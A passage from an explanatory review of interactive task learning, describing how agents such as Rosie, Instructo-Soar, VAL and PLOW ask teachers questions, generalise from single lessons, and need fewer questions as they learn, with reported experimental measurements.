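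Mohan and colleagues checked this by teaching Rosie the same tasks from different starting points. When it knew only its primitive actions, it started side conversations about objects and spatial relations. When they gave it that knowledge beforehand, it skipped those conversations. The tests were run in simulation, and Rosie's questions always got appropriate answers, so the results show that the bookkeeping works but not how well it would cope with an inexperienced teacher.

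The teacher may also open a segment, for example to teach a colour that Rosie has not asked about. But Rosie has no explicit model of what the teacher is trying to do. According to Mohan and colleagues, its rules make it treat every command as something to carry out and every question from the teacher as a test of its knowledge, and assume that every reply will be informative. If Rosie can't parse a sentence, it asks the teacher to rephrase it. It can learn new words this way but not new kinds of sentence, so the teacher has to find a form that its designers provided for.

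A teacher can sometimes answer without words. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves discs or blocks between three positions, showing the final stack is easier than describing it. Rosie can extract the goal from this demonstration. For ordinary tasks, it can also infer a goal from what the teacher's steps accomplished.

### Asking about an object that is out of sight

The table-top robot could see everything it needed, so its questions were about words, goals and actions. A robot that moves around a building can understand every word of a command and still be unable to continue because the object is in another room. *Interactively Learning Strategies for Handling References to Unseen or Unknown Objects* (Mininger and Laird, 2016) studied this problem with a wheeled robot that ran Rosie, drove between rooms and carried out errands. The 2012 team had already raised a related question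 about when a robot should investigate for itself and when it should ask, since one side of a block on the table-top might be hidden.

When the teacher refers to "the stapler", Rosie looks for a match first in the conversation so far, then in its current view, its short-term memory and its long-term memory. If it finds nothing, then instead of asking immediately it creates an internal placeholder with whatever the teacher has said about the object, much as it creates an entry for an unfamiliar verb. The phrase "a stapler" always gets a new placeholder, because the teacher has no particular stapler in mind. Rosie asks immediately only if several objects match, with a question such as "Which red block?"

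Rosie can plan with a placeholder for an object it can't see, and looks for the object only when a step requires it to be visible. In one lesson, the teacher tells it to deliver a package to Alice, and explains that the goal is for Alice to be holding the package. The package is in view but Alice is not. Rosie plans to pick up the package, find Alice and give it to her. It picks up the package by itself, then says, "I cannot find Alice. Can you help?"

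Rosie orders its ways of finding things from the most specific and efficient to the most general:

1. It uses a location that is already in short-term memory.
2. It retrieves a likely location from long-term memory.
3. It asks the teacher.
4. It searches, by turning in a circle to scan the room or by driving through all the rooms it knows.

Rosie thus asks after searching its memory but before searching the building. When Rosie asks where the red box is, the teacher can name the room, tell the robot where to go, or fetch the box and put it in front of the robot. If the teacher says "I don't know", Rosie can still drive around looking for the box, though it could not learn what "store" means that way.

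The request for help finding Alice is broader. Rosie makes it after every method it could use has failed, and the teacher may answer with a fact or a new method. Here the teacher says, "Think of an office of Alice." Rosie looks up Alice's office in semantic memory, assumes she is there, drives there, finds her and hands over the package. It keeps the method for later searches. If such an assumption turns out to be false, Rosie removes it and tries something else.

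Mininger and Laird tested Rosie's ways of finding things in a simulated building with eight rooms, thirty objects and eight people. They asked Rosie to find 20 things, and after each request every object and person had a 20% chance of moving. Rosie failed 90% of the time when it used only short-term memory, but always succeeded when it could physically search the building. Memory reduced the number of rooms it had to visit, and with short-term memory, long-term memory and search it visited an average of 3.75 rooms per request. A version that started without the long-term-memory and search methods, and learned them from the teacher in five lessons, did about as well, with an average of 3.6 rooms.

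Mininger and Laird left questions out of this comparison because a question's value depends on the teacher. The robot could manage without asking where things were in a building of that size if someone was willing to wait. The experiment did not measure how much driving a question would save or how often a teacher would know the answer.

In other lessons, the teacher gives Rosie a question to ask someone else. For the task "Guide Bob", the goal is to be in the "desired location", a phrase that Rosie cannot connect to any place. When Rosie asks what to do next, the teacher tells it to ask, "Where do you want to go?" Bob says the kitchen. Rosie asks the teacher again what to do, and the teacher tells it to remember the answer as the desired location. The next time Rosie guides someone, it will store the answer this way without help.

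To teach Rosie in this way, a teacher has to know which of its memories is likely to hold the answer and how to phrase the instruction. "Recall the stapler in a location" makes Rosie search episodic memory for the place where it last saw a stapler, while "think" makes it search semantic memory for a fact. Mininger and Laird acknowledge that this takes expertise, and one goal of their future work is to let people without it teach the robot.

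## How one answer removes many later questions

To explain why memorising a teacher's answers is not enough, Huffman and Laird give the example of a robot that has to block open an office door. The robot asks how, and the teacher tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. If the robot memorises this, it will look for a red block every time it has to hold a door open, and will have to ask again when there isn't one.

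The object used to hold the door open doesn't have to be a block or a particular colour, but it does have to be heavy enough, which the teacher didn't mention. A useful rule would therefore be to pick up any object that weighs more than, say, five pounds and use it to block the door open.

A learner might find this rule by comparing many examples, but the teacher would have to supply them. Instructo-Soar and Rosie instead use explanation-based learning, which can produce such a rule from a single example if the agent has enough background knowledge.

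### How explanation-based learning works

In explanation-based learning, the learner uses what it already knows to prove that a taught step leads from the starting state to the goal. It then keeps only the conditions the proof depended on. In these Soar agents, the proof is a simulation that reaches the goal, and chunking turns the facts the simulation relied on into a rule.

Soar's developers did not design chunking for this purpose. According to *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar*, they developed it independently, and it is similar to explanation-based generalisation but not the same. Soar does not learn new rules by default, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a page of its current manual, so a designer who wants an agent to learn in this way has to turn chunking on.

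The robot learns which action to take from the teacher's answer and uses its background knowledge to explain why the action works. If it didn't know that heavy objects are harder to push, it could not learn the rule about weight from the lesson with the red block.

Instructo-Soar explains each instruction separately and learns a rule for each. Some earlier programs instead explained a whole lesson and stored it as one plan. With separate rules, the agent can choose each step to suit the current situation. Huffman and Laird also cite evidence that people work this way. VanLehn and Jones reported in 1991 that students who explain a worked example to themselves go through it line by line and almost never look for a plan that covers all the lines.

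### Learning to pick up the red block

Huffman and Laird illustrate the full process, which takes several stages, with a lesson in picking up a block. The teacher says "Pick up the red block", but Instructo-Soar doesn't know the verb. It creates a new operator, new-op14, with one slot for the object to pick up, and then asks for instructions. The teacher tells it to go to the yellow table, raise its arm, move the arm above the block, lower the arm, close its hand and raise the arm again.

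As in any lesson on a new task, the agent puts off explaining these steps and keeps a literal record of them. For example, it records that to pick up this red block, it was first told to move to the yellow table. The record is a by-product of rules the agent learns as it reads each sentence. These rules store the sentence's meaning so that the agent can work out what later sentences refer to, and they also store which task each instruction belonged to and its place in the sequence.

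When the teacher says the operation is finished, the agent has to work out the goal of "pick up". It compares the final state with the starting state and guesses that everything that changed is part of the goal. In Huffman's transcript, the guess has five parts. One is that the robot stands next to the table. Three concern the gripper, which must be shut, lifted and holding the block, and the last is that the block has been lifted too. The teacher rejects the part about the table and approves the other four.

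This method of guessing misses anything that matters but doesn't change during the lesson. If the robot were learning to build a model stoplight from coloured blocks, the colours would be essential but would stay the same, so the teacher would have to add them to the list.

The agent can now repeat the task without asking anything, but only with the same block and from the same starting position. To learn more, it recalls the instructions and simulates them from the start. In the simulation, it moves to the table, positions its arm above the block, lowers the arm and closes its hand. Because the block is small, the agent is now holding it. When it raises the arm, the block rises too, and all four finishing conditions are met.

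Huffman traces what chunking does with this simulation. The starting state included the colours of the block and the table, but the simulation never used them, so they drop out. It did use the facts that the block was on the table, that the robot was somewhere else, that the block was small and that the gripper was open. Chunking turns these facts into conditions and replaces the particular block and table with variables, which can stand for any object and any table. From the instruction to move to the yellow table, the agent learns this rule:

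> If the goal is to pick up an object, the object is small and on a table, the robot is not at that table, and its gripper is open, then propose moving to that table.

The teacher specified a yellow table, but the rule identifies the table by what is on it. The condition about size comes from the agent's own knowledge that its hand can't close around a large object.

The agent learns a similar rule for each of the other steps. If the teacher then asks for the green block, the rules fire one after another as their conditions are met, and the robot picks it up without asking a question. The robot can also start partway through the procedure, or respond if another robot takes the block. The literal record allowed neither, because its steps did not depend on the state of the world.

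The rules still cover only situations like the one in the lesson. When the teacher asks the robot in a later lesson to pick up a block while it is already holding another, the robot doesn't know how, so the teacher has to tell it to put the first block down. The robot learns this as an extension of "pick up". Huffman and Laird accept such extra questions because the alternative is to reason in advance about every situation in which the robot might need to pick something up.

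One answer can also affect an action that the teacher didn't mention. After the teacher has explained that green blocks are explosive, the agent refuses to grasp them, but the teacher can still lead it through the movements of a grasp without using that word. When told to close its gripper around the block, the agent obeys, recognises that it is in a bad state and opens the gripper again. From then on, it won't close its gripper around anything explosive. The agent learns this only after closing the gripper, which might be too late with a real explosive. Huffman and Laird say that simulating every action beforehand would suit dangerous situations, but they did not build an agent that could switch to this mode.

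### Explaining the whole lesson at once or one step at a time

The agent also needs a policy for when to run these simulations. Huffman and Laird compared two extremes. With immediate explanation, the agent simulates the whole lesson as soon as the first run is over, and learns a general rule for every step. With step-by-step explanation, it waits until someone asks for the same task again from the same starting state. Before each step, it recalls only that step's instruction and simulates it. If the simulation can then reach the goal using the agent's general rules, the agent learns a rule for the step. Otherwise it carries out the instruction as recorded.

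They measured the difference for "pick up" in decision cycles, the cycles in which Soar selects operators. Each cycle lasted about 35 milliseconds on their computer.

| | Immediate | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Longest pause without any outward action | 304 cycles (about 11 seconds) | 75 cycles (about 2 seconds) |
| Most time spent on explanation in any one run | 304 cycles | 294 cycles |
| Further runs needed to learn a general rule for every step of an N-step lesson | None | N |
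| Where each simulation starts | The reconstructed starting state | The actual current state |

The two methods involve almost the same amount of explanation in a single run, but the step-by-step agent spreads it between movements. It also makes fewer prediction errors. When an agent simulates a long sequence, each step starts from the predicted result of the one before, so small mistakes in its knowledge can add up. The simulation may then miss the goal or, more rarely, appear to reach it too early. A step-by-step agent has already carried out the earlier steps, so it starts each simulation from the real state of the world.

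The drawback is that the agent needs many runs to learn the whole task, starting with the last step. On the second run, it can explain only the final step, because that step leads straight to the goal. On the third run, it can explain the step before, because it now has a general rule for the step that follows. The agent learns one earlier step per run until it reaches the first.

The teacher doesn't have to repeat the lesson during these runs, since the agent still has its literal record. But until the rules reach the first step, a request for a different block may lead to new questions. Immediate explanation avoids this, so it is better when questions are burdensome and the robot has time to stand still. Huffman and Laird set which method their agent used, and it could not choose between them according to time pressure.

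Step-by-step learning also makes the agent speed up with practice much as people do. The time people need to perform a skill tends to follow a power law, in which each doubling of practice cuts the time by about the same proportion. The agent's times for picking up a block and for moving one block to the left of another both came close to a power law, with a correlation of 0.98.

This evidence that the agent learns as people do is weaker than it may appear. The agent speeds up because it has general rules for more of the steps on each run. It stops improving once it has a rule for every step, whereas a true power law never levels off. Soar can also use a rule after learning it once. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* reports that researchers who wanted to model human learning of procedures closely had to change the architecture so that an agent had to learn a rule several times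 before using it.

### Why a hierarchy speeds up step-by-step learning

A teacher can shorten this process by dividing the task into smaller tasks. A flat lesson of N steps takes N further runs to generalise fully, because each run produces a rule for only one more step. If the teacher arranges the same steps in a regular hierarchy of H levels, with the same number of items in every group, each group contains the H-th root of N items. The number of runs is then:

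H × N^(1/H)

A task of nine steps can be taught as three subtasks of three steps each, so that N = 9 and H = 2. On each run, the agent carries out all three subtasks and can generalise one more step in each, so after three runs it has learned all three in general form. It can't generalise the top level before then, because it can't simulate a subtask all the way through until it has general rules for carrying it out. The top level also has three items, so it takes three more runs. That makes 2 × √9 = 6 runs, compared with nine for the flat lesson.

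The number of runs saved grows with the length of the task. By the same formula, a task of 64 steps would take 64 runs if taught flat, 16 with two levels and 12 with three.

Huffman and Laird tested the idea by teaching the agent to move one block to the left of another. The flat lesson took nine runs to generalise and the hierarchical one took six, not counting the first run, in which the teacher gave the instructions. The hierarchy was irregular, with "grasp" inside "pick up", "pick up" inside the whole task, and no more than three instructions in any group. The formula gives exactly six runs for two regular levels and about 6.2 for three (3 × 9^(1/3)). The result supports the general claim that shorter groups speed up learning, but a single task with an irregular hierarchy can't confirm the formula.

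The hierarchical lesson also required more teaching at the start, with 13 instructions instead of 9. But the agent learned extra operators, such as "grasp" and "pick up", which a teacher could use in later lessons.

These formulas apply only to step-by-step explanation. Comparing Rosie with Instructo-Soar, Mohan and Laird write that the earlier system needed n instructed executions to learn a task of n actions. That overstates the burden on the teacher, who gave the instructions only once even when the agent explained them step by step. With immediate explanation, the agent didn't need the extra executions either.

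### How Rosie generalises from one lesson

Rosie explains the whole lesson once it has completed the task. One objection to doing this in Instructo-Soar was that the agent had to reconstruct its starting state, but Rosie can retrieve that state from episodic memory. Rosie also gets its goal from the teacher, so it doesn't have to guess the goal from what changed.

In the lesson on storing a cylinder, the agent learns a rule for each action. For example, it learns to close the pantry if it is storing an object, the object is in the pantry and the pantry is open. It also learns a rule for recognising that it has finished, by imagining a state in which the object is in the pantry and the pantry is closed, and checking that this would meet the goal.

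Mohan and Laird give three reasons why such rules apply beyond the lesson. First, Rosie describes the scene in terms of relations such as "in" and "on", so the exact position of the cylinder is not part of the rule. Second, explanation removes the relations that made no difference. Third, Rosie replaces some of the particular objects with variables, using the wording of the command to decide which ones.

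If the teacher says "Store the red cylinder", Rosie turns the cylinder into a variable because it appears in the command. The pantry appears only in the goal and the instructions, so Rosie treats it as a fixed part of what "store" means. In "Move the cylinder to the garbage", both the object and the place appear in the command, so both become variables. If Rosie turned everything into a variable, it would lose the information that "store" involves the pantry.

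Mohan and colleagues used a simulation of the table-top robot to test how many later questions one answer can remove. They taught Rosie one example of each of three tasks and then gave it random commands.

| Task | Possible commands | Possible starting states |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object to a place | 16 | 2 |
| Shift an object to a place | 16 | 4 |
| Store an object | 4 | 4 |

Rosie carried out the random commands correctly. When the researchers inspected the rules, they found that one lesson was enough for every possible command. The rules also depended on the starting state, so Rosie didn't try to open the pantry if it was already open.

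Rosie can also leave out unnecessary steps when it learns a task. In one example, the teacher wants a cylinder in the garbage but has Rosie put it in the pantry first, then move it to the garbage. An agent that memorised the lesson would go by way of the pantry every time. Rosie instead learns to pick up the object and put it directly in the place named in the command, because the detour doesn't help achieve the goal.

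One lesson isn't always enough. Mohan and Laird ran trials in which every attempt began in a random state and Rosie was not allowed to search for missing steps by itself. Rosie kept asking questions for a few attempts before it could do the task without help, probably because some lessons leave out a step that another starting state would require. For example, if the pantry happens to be open when the teacher first explains "store", the teacher doesn't tell Rosie to open it.

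Rosie can also ask fewer questions in one task because of what it learned in another. Storing and cooking both involve putting an object in a particular place. If the teacher has already taught "place" as its own task, one instruction to place the object can replace separate instructions to pick it up and put it down.

Rosie can't learn that the same verb requires different places for different objects, because every object named in the command becomes a variable. In Mohan and Laird's example, after Rosie learns to store eggs, it would put rice in the same place, and vice versa. Later versions had the same limitation. In *Interactively Learning a Blend of Goal-Based and Procedural Tasks* (2018), Mininger and Laird say they would currently use a different verb to teach a variation on a task.

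### When the agent can't explain the lesson

All this depends on a successful simulation. When Huffman and Laird removed Instructo-Soar's knowledge that closing its hand around a block meant holding it, the agent had to guess the conditions for each step using two rules of thumb. The first is that if an action involves one object and the goal involves another, any close relationship between them probably matters. The robot was moving to the yellow table to pick up the red block, which was on the table, so it made the block being on the table a condition. The second is that an action is probably useful only if its main effect has not already happened, so another condition was that the robot was not already at the table.

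The agent presented these guesses to the teacher, who approved them. The resulting rule differs from the one that the agent had learned by explanation:

| | Rule learned by explanation | Guessed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Any kind | Blocks only |
| Size of object | Small | Any size |
| Location of object | On a table where the robot is not | On a table where the robot is not |
| Gripper | Open | Open or closed |

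The guessed rule is too narrow because it applies only to blocks. If the teacher asks for some other small object, the agent will have to ask for help again. The rule is also too broad because it applies to blocks that are too large for the gripper. If the teacher asks for one of those, the robot sets off for the table without asking for help.

Guessing also makes more work for the teacher, who has to check the conditions of every step. The next instruction was to move the arm above the block, and the agent guessed only that the arm should not already be there. The teacher had to add that the robot must first be at the table. Without this correction, the agent would have proposed both moves at once on later runs and needed more instruction to choose between them. Huffman compares the teacher to a programmer, who has to think about how the conditions and effects of actions interact in every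 possible situation. He suggests that an agent could instead watch what each action does and compare the result with its prediction, but he did not build this into Instructo-Soar.

Earlier versions of Rosie learned no policy for a task if they couldn't explain the whole lesson. Mininger and Laird's version works backwards from the last step and tries to explain each step separately. If it can show that a step leads to the goal, it learns a general rule. Otherwise, it treats the step as a goal in itself and adds it to the front of an ordered list of subgoals.

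In one example, the teacher told Rosie to deliver a package to David, with the goal that David would be holding it. The researchers had removed Rosie's knowledge that picking up an object results in holding it, so Rosie couldn't plan the delivery and asked what to do. The teacher told it to pick up the package, and Rosie could then work out that it should find David and give him the package. Afterwards, it learned general rules for finding the person and handing over the object, but it stored picking up the object as the first subgoal without an explanation for it.

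Even this unexplained step is more flexible than a memorised instruction. Suppose the teacher next tells Rosie to deliver a soda to Bethany, and there is no soda in the room. Rosie can't pick one up yet, but it can search for a way to make that possible. Without asking the teacher, it finds that it should look for a soda first and adds a rule for doing so.

The same method lets Rosie learn tasks that have no final goal. A robot that patrols a building, for example, may end up where it started, with nothing in the world changed. The teacher taught Rosie to lead a tour in four steps: go to the main office, say what it is, go to the copy room and say what people can do there. Rosie couldn't explain any of these steps in terms of a goal, so it stored all four in order and could then lead the tour without further instruction. If the teacher had included a pointless detour, Rosie would have repeated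 it on every tour, because it had no basis for leaving any step out.

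## How fast the questions fall away: the measurements

An agent that generalises from its teacher's answers should need fewer of them as it gains experience. The most direct measurement of this comes from the 2012 tests of the table-top version of Rosie. Mohan and colleagues gave the robot a series of commands that combined randomly chosen verbs, prepositions and objects. The commands drew on fifteen concepts (nine nouns and adjectives, three prepositions and three actions), and Rosie knew none of the words for them at the start.

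On the first command, Rosie started 24 interactions with its teacher. A single command can lead to that many because one gap in Rosie's knowledge exposes another, as in the lesson on storing an orange triangle. Later commands led to fewer interactions, until the only one left was the teacher giving the command.

Because the commands were random combinations, Rosie must have been reusing what it had learned in new situations. But with only fifteen concepts, any robot that remembered the answers would soon have run out of questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each command involves five concepts picked at random, and that the robot permanently learns each concept the first time it comes up. The table shows how many unfamiliar concepts a command would then contain on average.

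| Command | Vocabulary of 15 concepts | Vocabulary of 150 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 5th | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 10th | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The robot learns equally well in both columns, but with the larger vocabulary the teacher is still explaining nearly four concepts on the tenth command. Real vocabularies are much larger than that. People use a small share of their words most of the time, so a robot would probably stop asking about common words early and keep encountering rare ones for years. The fall from 24 is therefore good evidence that Rosie keeps and reuses what it learns, but a poor basis for predicting how soon a household robot would stop asking.

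The teaching was also better than an agent would get in most homes. Soar Technology, a company in Ann Arbor, ran the tests. Mohan and colleagues say their design assumes a teacher who knows the state of the world perfectly and is unlikely to make mistakes.

### Why some concepts need more examples

In separate tests, the same team measured how many examples Rosie needed for each kind of concept. The testers questioned Rosie about a set of examples in random order, for instance by showing it a block and asking what colour it was. If Rosie didn't know or gave the wrong answer, they told it the right one, and the block became a training example. They repeated this, aiming for two error-free rounds in a row. The figures are averages over three runs.

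| Kind of concept | Number taught | Examples needed | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 4 | 1 per colour | 100% |
| Size | 2 | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Shape | 4 | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Preposition | 6 | 3.17 per preposition | 94% |
| Action command | 5 patterns, from 3 verbs | 1.26 per command | 100% |

Rosie classifies a block by comparing it with examples it has already seen. For colour, it compares the average amounts of red, green and blue in the camera's view of the block. Each foam block was a single colour and there were only four colours, so one example of each was enough. Shape was harder to learn from the features the vision system extracted, even though the team used only shapes with a distinctive outline from above. Rosie needed 12.9 examples per shape, or about 52 in total. Each round had only 12 blocks, so collecting them would have taken more than four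 rounds even if Rosie had been wrong about every block.

The number of examples Rosie needed also varied between prepositions. It learned "behind", in the sense of directly behind, from one example, because a single arrangement shows how the two objects line up. It needed an average of 4.67 examples for "near". One example shows only one distance, and Rosie has to see several to work out how far apart two objects can be and still count as near each other.

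Action commands needed few examples because Rosie can explain why the steps work. The testers made learning harder by starting some trials with a block already in the robot's gripper and by randomly adding unnecessary actions to the instructions. Even so, two examples of moving one thing to the right of another were enough for all 64 commands of that form. In a final test with five random commands for each pattern, Rosie carried out all 25 correctly.

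Mohan and colleagues see this uneven effort as an advantage of interactive learning. The robot collects many examples of difficult concepts and few of easy ones, so the teacher doesn't have to guess how many each concept will need.

However, the table counts examples, and many of these probably did not come from Rosie's questions. If Rosie mistakes one shape for another, it has an answer, so it has no reason to ask. In these tests, a person checked every answer and corrected the wrong ones. Without that person, Rosie might have asked about each shape once and then kept making mistakes.

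### Starting with some of the knowledge

When Mohan and colleagues varied what the simulated Rosie knew before its lessons, they also counted the utterances by Rosie and its instructor and sorted them by the kind of knowledge Rosie was trying to acquire. Each piece of prior knowledge removed a different kind of question.

| What Rosie knew beforehand, apart from its primitive actions | What it still had to learn from the teacher |
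|---|---|
| Nothing | Words for objects, spatial relations, and the task |
| How to recognise objects from their descriptions | Spatial relations and the task |
| Objects and spatial relations | The task's goal and actions |
| Objects, spatial relations and the task | Nothing |

The researchers also looked at which operators Rosie selected while it stored a blue cylinder. When it knew nothing, many of the operators were for managing the conversation, interpreting sentences and learning words. When it knew everything, most were for the task itself, and it finished much sooner. Mohan and colleagues compare this to models of human learning in ACT-R, another cognitive architecture, where the steps for looking up and interpreting instructions drop out with practice.

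The researchers gave Rosie the extra knowledge directly instead of having it learn through practice, so the comparison doesn't show how many lessons Rosie would need to get from the first row of the table to the last.

### Games and a barracks patrol

Rosie has learned much larger tasks than storing a cylinder, but researchers paid less attention to counting its questions on them. The 2013 model learned the Tower of Hanoi, Frogs and Toads, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and the 8-puzzle. For each, the teacher explained the legal moves and the goal, and Rosie looked for a solution by simulating moves, so it did not need to ask how to win.

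Rosie could reuse earlier lessons in these games. If it already knew "move" and "next to", it didn't need to ask about them when it learned the 8-puzzle. This should make each new game quicker to teach than the last. Mohan and colleagues show the range of games Rosie could learn and give a sample of the conversation, but they don't report how many questions any game took, so it is unclear whether the fifth game took fewer than the first.

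The longest task Rosie had learned by 2022 was guarding a simulated barracks. In *A Demonstration of Compositional, Hierarchical Interactive Task Learning*, Mininger and Laird (2022) taught it three main tasks in a single session: inspecting a room, raising a fire alarm and standing guard.

The inspection task differs by room. At a sentry post, Rosie makes sure a sentry is present, and fetches a fire extinguisher from the supply room if the post doesn't have one. In the mess hall it puts away condiments and clears up plates, and in the motor pool it locks the vehicles. To stand guard, it asks the commanding officer who will relieve it and remembers the name. It then repeats its round of inspections until it sees that person.

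The teaching session lasted 17 minutes and involved 224 individual tasks. Mininger and Laird then told Rosie to stand guard in a slightly varied situation. It worked for 28 minutes and carried out 389 individual tasks without asking any more questions, presumably not counting the question to the commanding officer, which is part of the job and not a sign that Rosie is stuck.

This is the most impressive of the Rosie results in scale. The task has conditions, loops and several levels of subtasks, and one session was enough for more than twenty minutes of independent work. But the result doesn't show how quickly the questions fell away, because Mininger and Laird print the teacher's instructions without Rosie's side of the conversation and don't report how many questions it asked during the 17 minutes. The later absence of questions would be more striking if Rosie had driven the lesson with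 100 questions than if it had asked 5 and mostly listened to a good teacher.

Conditions were also favourable. Rosie already knew the objects, people and places in the barracks, and how to get around and perform simple actions. The simulation identified every object for it without error. Mininger and Laird acknowledge that the language was restricted and that tasks could vary only within limits. With a teacher who had different habits, or in a less predictable barracks, Rosie might therefore have started asking questions again.

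### Systems built without Soar

Questions can fall away in the same way in a system without impasses or chunking. *Interactive Learning of Hierarchical Tasks From Dialog With GPT* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) describes the first version of VAL, which uses a GPT language model to split the teacher's sentence into steps and match each step to an action it knows. If a step has no match, VAL asks what it means. It processes the reply in the same way, asking about any unfamiliar steps, until every step is broken down into actions it knows. An ordinary program runs this procedure and stores the definitions, so the language model doesn't determine when VAL asks.

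In their sample conversation, one of the authors tells VAL to move a pepper to the counter, put it away and clean the counter. Moving the pepper takes three questions, because VAL hasn't learned "move" or either of the two steps that define it, picking the pepper up and putting it on the counter. Putting the pepper away takes one question, because the author defines this as moving it to the cabinet, and VAL has now learned to move things. Cleaning the counter also takes one, because it means putting away the salt, and VAL has just learned to put things away.

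The questions thus fall from three per task to one within a single command. However, the author knew the system and based the lesson on tasks from an earlier study by Suddrey and colleagues, and the structure of those tasks suits this kind of reuse. VAL also had no kitchen, real or simulated, so nothing could go wrong when it applied a definition to a new object.

The fuller version of *VAL* used a kitchen from a simplified form of the video game Overcooked. Twelve people from university communities each taught VAL to make onion soup. It started with only two actions, moving to an object and pressing the space bar. If a participant told it to cook an onion, it asked how. If the answer began with getting an onion, it asked how to do that too, and might learn that this meant going to the onion and pressing the space bar.

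Nine of the twelve participants got VAL to complete every stage, from picking up the onion to delivering the soup. Two got the soup cooked but not served, and one completed no stage. Software crashes ended the sessions of two of these three. All twelve were experienced programmers, so they were not typical teachers, but they had only a short tutorial and could phrase their instructions as they liked, whereas Rosie's teachers had to use the kinds of sentence it could parse.

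The study shows that newcomers can answer an agent's questions well enough to teach it something, but each participant taught only one task, so it does not show that the questions become rarer. Lawley and MacLellan seem to have considered testing this, since their survey form includes a statement that VAL asked for less clarification in the second task than in the first. Their published results include no second task and no responses to that statement. They expect that VAL, after learning to cook an onion, could cook a tomato without asking any more questions.

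Some of VAL's questions did not become rarer. It asked participants to confirm almost every decision the language model made, such as how to split up a sentence or which objects the sentence referred to, because the researchers needed the answers to measure accuracy. Participants approved 81% of the model's choices about which parts of a new task should be variable. They approved 97% of its matches between steps and known actions when VAL used GPT-4, and 82% when it used the weaker GPT-3.5.

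VAL stored definitions but not confirmations, so it asked again even when a participant repeated a command like "press space". Many participants complained that this was tedious. Lawley and MacLellan suggest storing the confirmations too. They also estimate that having the language model check its own matches would remove about 80% of the questions about them and add very few errors. But VAL could not have dropped every check, because ten of the twelve participants used its undo button, with a median of six times per session.

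*PUMICE* (2019), which learns tasks on a phone, asks recursively in a similar way. Its developers had found that people often use vague concepts in their instructions, especially when they state conditions. If a user says to order a cold drink when it's hot, PUMICE asks what "hot" means and where to find the temperature. The user can answer in words or by demonstrating on the screen, and PUMICE stores the concept for later tasks. Ten people taught it four tasks each, which would be enough to look for a fall in questions. But the study had no comparison group, such as users whose agent forgot each concept after the task, so it would be hard to tell whether any fall came from stored answers or from users learning to give clearer instructions.

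### Comparisons with agents that do not ask

Asking fewer questions over time is useful only if the agent also does the job, and does it better or with less effort from the teacher than an agent that never asks. Few researchers have tested this. One of the closest attempts is an evaluation of PLOW, which learns to carry out tasks in a web browser, such as finding hotels near an address. In *PLOW* (Allen, Chambers and colleagues, 2007), the user demonstrates a task once while describing each step. The description gives PLOW much of the information that other agents would have to ask for. For instance, if the user says "an address", PLOW assumes the address will be different next time.

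PLOW asks a question when the demonstration leaves something unspecified. If the user shows it how to move to the next page of results, it asks how many results to collect. The user can reply with a number of pages or items, or with a condition, such as stopping when the hotels are more than two miles away.

In August 2006, independent evaluators trained 16 people to use PLOW and three other task-learning systems. Of the others, one learned entirely by watching the user, one had a graphical editor for procedures, and one used a specialised query language. The evaluators then gave the participants ten tasks that the developers had not seen, and one working day to teach as many as they liked with whichever systems they preferred. Thirteen people chose PLOW at least once, compared with eight for the next most popular system. Participants taught 55 tasks, 30 of them with PLOW. When the evaluators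 ran the tasks with new inputs, those taught with PLOW scored highest, averaging 2.2 out of 4. PLOW's average was 2.82 on tasks its developers had been able to prepare for.

These results favour a learner that converses over one that only watches, and the evaluators had no stake in the outcome. But the four systems differed in many ways besides their use of questions, and the users' commentary may have mattered far more than the questions did. Allen and colleagues did not count PLOW's questions, and they concede that none of the systems was easy to use, since 16 people working a full day taught only about three tasks each.

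*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, testing language-model agents on requests that leave out details, with and without the chance to ask for clarification. Without questions, the agents succeeded about 15% of the time on average. With a moderate number of questions allowed, they succeeded more than 21% of the time, but allowing still more made them less effective, apparently because the extra exchanges distracted them. The paper measures success only on the current task, so it doesn't show whether an answer reduces the need for later questions.

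To measure how fast an agent's questions fall away, researchers need to follow one agent through a long series of tasks. *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy, 2026) follows a simulated agent as it builds 40 toy trucks in a row, and repeats this with 30 different series. The agent starts without any knowledge of trucks or their parts, and new kinds of both keep appearing. If it can't find a part it needs, it asks the teacher, for example, "Is there a dumper?" The constant supply of new parts also means the agent doesn't soon run out of words to learn, as it would with a small, fixed vocabulary.

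Park and colleagues, though, mainly measured the running total of errors rather than the number of questions. They compared four versions of the agent that could learn different things from the same teacher. The version that could learn general rules, such as "dump trucks have a dumper", needed less experience to adapt than versions that could learn only the names of parts or remember individual corrections. So the content of an answer seems to matter, as well as whether the agent gets one.

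A count of questions can also mislead, because some questions are pointless. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for different kinds of user, recorded 609 questions from a range of current models. Of these, 53% were about requirements the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. If such an agent asked half as many questions a month later, it might have learned from the answers, or it might only be reading its instructions more carefully.

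In *Learning Task Knowledge*, Salvucci, Laird and colleagues proposed some measures that would separate these explanations. One is to have a person who has worked with the agent before and a person new to it each teach it the same task, and see whether it asks the familiar teacher fewer questions. Another is to count the interactions the agent needs to learn a task that resembles an earlier one. A third is to make the teaching worse on purpose, for example by deleting more and more words from the instructions, and see how well the agent still learns. They thought the field was too young to settle on a benchmark, but saw advantages in a standard set of simple tasks that researchers could give to both people and machines.

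The 2012 tests of Rosie tried a mild version of this last idea by adding unnecessary actions to the instructions. Rosie coped well, but an unnecessary step is one of the easier faults for it to handle, because its explanation of the lesson leaves out anything that didn't help. A missing step would be a better test of asking, since Rosie would have to notice the gap and ask for the step.

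## Asking a language model before asking the human

Even an agent that never repeats a question has to ask about each fact once, and some tasks involve many separate facts. A robot that tidies a kitchen needs to know where each object belongs, and learning where the ketchup goes doesn't help it place the corkscrew. At first, the teacher may have to describe the right place for almost every object in the room.

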